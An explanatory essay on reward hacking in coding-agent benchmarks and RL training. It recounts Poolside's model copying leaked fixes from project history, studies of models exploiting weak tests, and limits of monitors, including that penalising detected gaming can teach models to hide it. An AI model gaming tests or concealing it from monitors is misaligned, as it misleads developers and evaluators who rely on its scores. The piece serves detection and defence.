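Terminal-Bench now gives a run a score of zero if the model exploits a loophole, and removes the whole submission if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. Submitters must provide transcripts of all passing runs, which a judging agent reads, and they can dispute its findings.

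Transcripts alone may not reveal a leak in the harness. A reviewer who sees an agent open an instruction file and follow it may take this for normal behaviour unless they also check how the file got there. An auditor should inspect the harness's code and everything it puts in the environment before the agent starts. If that includes the tests, the runs are compromised, even if the developer didn't intend it.

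### Poolside's 20-point weekend

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training therefore reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including copying an answer.

Poolside's sudden gain on SWE-bench Pro happened during this kind of training and came from fixes left in the project history. According to Adams and colleagues, the gain took the unfinished Laguna M.1 model to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Chance could not explain the gain, because the difference between two independent scores near 50% on a benchmark of 731 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

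The staff became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such gain. In the transcripts, they found the model searching the history for terms from the task, opening the change that fixed the problem, and calling it exactly what was needed.

Deleting the later history and telling agents not to copy solutions did not end the gaming. Poolside also began building model judges to flag known kinds of gaming. These worked well in early tests, but Adams and colleagues point out that such judges catch only methods that have already been described to them. Poolside therefore made transcript review continuous, with both people and models reading samples, and began recording the agents' network requests. Some of the exploits had first been found by reviewing transcripts.

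Poolside's *Laguna M.1* reports that the finished model scored 49.2%, averaged over four runs in repaired environments. A judge and human reviewers found no significant gaming in those runs. The difference between this score and the earlier 64% doesn't measure the gaming exactly, because the model had changed in the meantime. But a company that had announced the weekend's result would have had to withdraw a claim to first place.

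### How readily models learn exploits

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak in the official environments for SWE-bench. The developers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, in environments that still contained the fixes, and tracked how often it tried to look them up by counting telltale commands. They then switched to repaired environments.

*Maco-RL* (2026) shows how strongly a leak can affect what a model learns. In an early training run on one set of coding tasks, the agent used exposed solutions in 12.3% of all attempts, but in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward and were therefore reinforced. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

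Other models learn exploits much more slowly. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their tests. Each problem also had a secure verifier, so the gap between a model's scores on the weak tests and on the verifier indicated how often it exploited the weak tests. In reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters hardly learned to exploit them unless instructed to. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

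EleutherAI then trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

The MiMo developers saw Qwen3-32B trying to copy fixes during training, so the slow learning EleutherAI found doesn't mean Qwen models are safe from this problem. Searching a project's history for a fix takes one ordinary command, but some of EleutherAI's exploits were hard to find even for the best open coding models of the time. How quickly a model learns to game a verifier seems to depend on the exploit as well as the model, so developers can't assume that a model that behaved well in one environment will behave well in another.

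Training can also reinforce false passes that involve no gaming. Some developers have a model answer each problem many times and train it on the answers that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model is right with probability p on a given problem, and the verifier accepts all correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, that share is

(1 − p)·f / (p + (1 − p)·f)

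With f at 5%, about 5% of the passing answers are wrong if the model solves the problem half the time, but 83% are wrong if it solves the problem in 1% of attempts. Developers often concentrate training on hard problems because a model learns little from ones it already solves. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning that leaves out tasks an early version of the model always or never passed, and uses the hardest of the rest most often. A task that the model cannot do but once passed by luck would stay in the training set and be used often.

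### Defences and their limits

The easiest defence is to limit the number of attempts and publish the limit with the rate. Terminal-Bench calls for five runs of each task, and Poolside averages its main results over four. In the retry example, averaging over four attempts gives 20%, while stopping at the first pass within four attempts gives 50%. But a limit on runs doesn't limit the attempts within each run. An agent can rewrite its program fifty times in one run and test it after each change, which gives it fifty attempts at the visible tests. The harness should record how often the agent ran them.

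Retries inflate the published rate less if one verifier selects the work and another scores it. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false passes only because they selected programs with the original tests and scored them with the larger set. In the ten-attempt example, suppose a second verifier checks the submitted work once and accepts every true success but only 5% of the first verifier's false passes. The reported rate falls from 69% to 44%, close to the true 42%. If the second verifier shares some of the first one's weaknesses and accepts half of the false passes, the reported rate is 56%. Two random halves of one set of tests are therefore a poor choice for the two verifiers. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) suggests getting different evidence by having an agent search for valid new inputs that expose mistakes the existing tests miss.

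Holding the second verifier back means the company can't use it to improve the pipeline's output. If both verifiers had to accept an attempt before the pipeline stopped, and their errors were independent, ten attempts would produce 48% true successes and fewer than 2% false passes. A company may reasonably want this much better output, but both verifiers would then have influenced the selection, so the company would need a third source of evidence, such as a human audit, to report the rate.

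Audit results should also stay out of the training signal. If a model earns rewards for satisfying the auditors, it may learn what they overlook, and their error rates will no longer apply. But developers also want to train the model not to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for risky patterns during training, such as a search for the original fix, and reduces the reward for the steps involved. This may improve the model's behaviour, but the monitor can't then be trusted to measure the improvement, because penalising only the gaming it detects can teach the model to hide its gaming. The company needs a separate audit, whose individual findings don't affect the reward, to find out whether the gaming has stopped or become harder to detect.

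Even an audit that never enters training loses some independence if developers use it to choose between versions. Each choice reveals a little about which behaviour scores well, so the company should limit how often developers see the results and regularly replace the held-out tasks. Replacing them also removes leaks that nobody has found. Good tasks are expensive, but testing only the chosen version, once, on the new set costs less than testing all twenty candidates and gives a fair estimate of the winner's rate.

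An agent should also be able to report that it cannot finish. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving models the option to ask for help greatly reduced how often some of them passed impossible tasks. Training can discourage such reports. Poolside's reward scheme gives 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or timeout, and a penalty of 0.1 for stopping after too few tool calls. The penalty is sensible because it keeps the model from giving up before checking its work. But an honest report of failure receives at most 0, while a hopeless attempt with a 5% chance of a false pass receives 0.05 on average.

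If an honest report of failure earned 0.1, the agent would do better to admit failure than to submit the hopeless attempt. But it would also give up on a task it had an 8% chance of solving, and it would still submit a bad attempt with a 30% chance of passing. Any value for this reward is therefore a compromise, and the reports count as failures in the success rate whatever the value.

A company should treat a sudden jump as a measurement fault until someone has explained it. That means reading the new passes, checking whether the environment contained the answers, and running the same version on fresh tasks. Sudden drops deserve the same treatment. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes building tests for agents that restore old software, and reports 28 defects in the tests' own verifiers. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one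 case. Most of the defects rejected correct work, which made the agents look worse than they were.

Poolside's comparison with other benchmarks worked because the leak had affected them differently. It may fail when several benchmarks share a leak. Adams and colleagues later found the same kind of leftover history in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. A model that learned to search project histories could improve on all of them at once, and the improvement would look like a general gain in ability. A leak that raises scores gradually may not produce a jump. To help detect such leaks, Poolside published the full transcripts of the final evaluation for every score in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), so outsiders can look for gaming that its own reviewers missed. Other developers could do the same.
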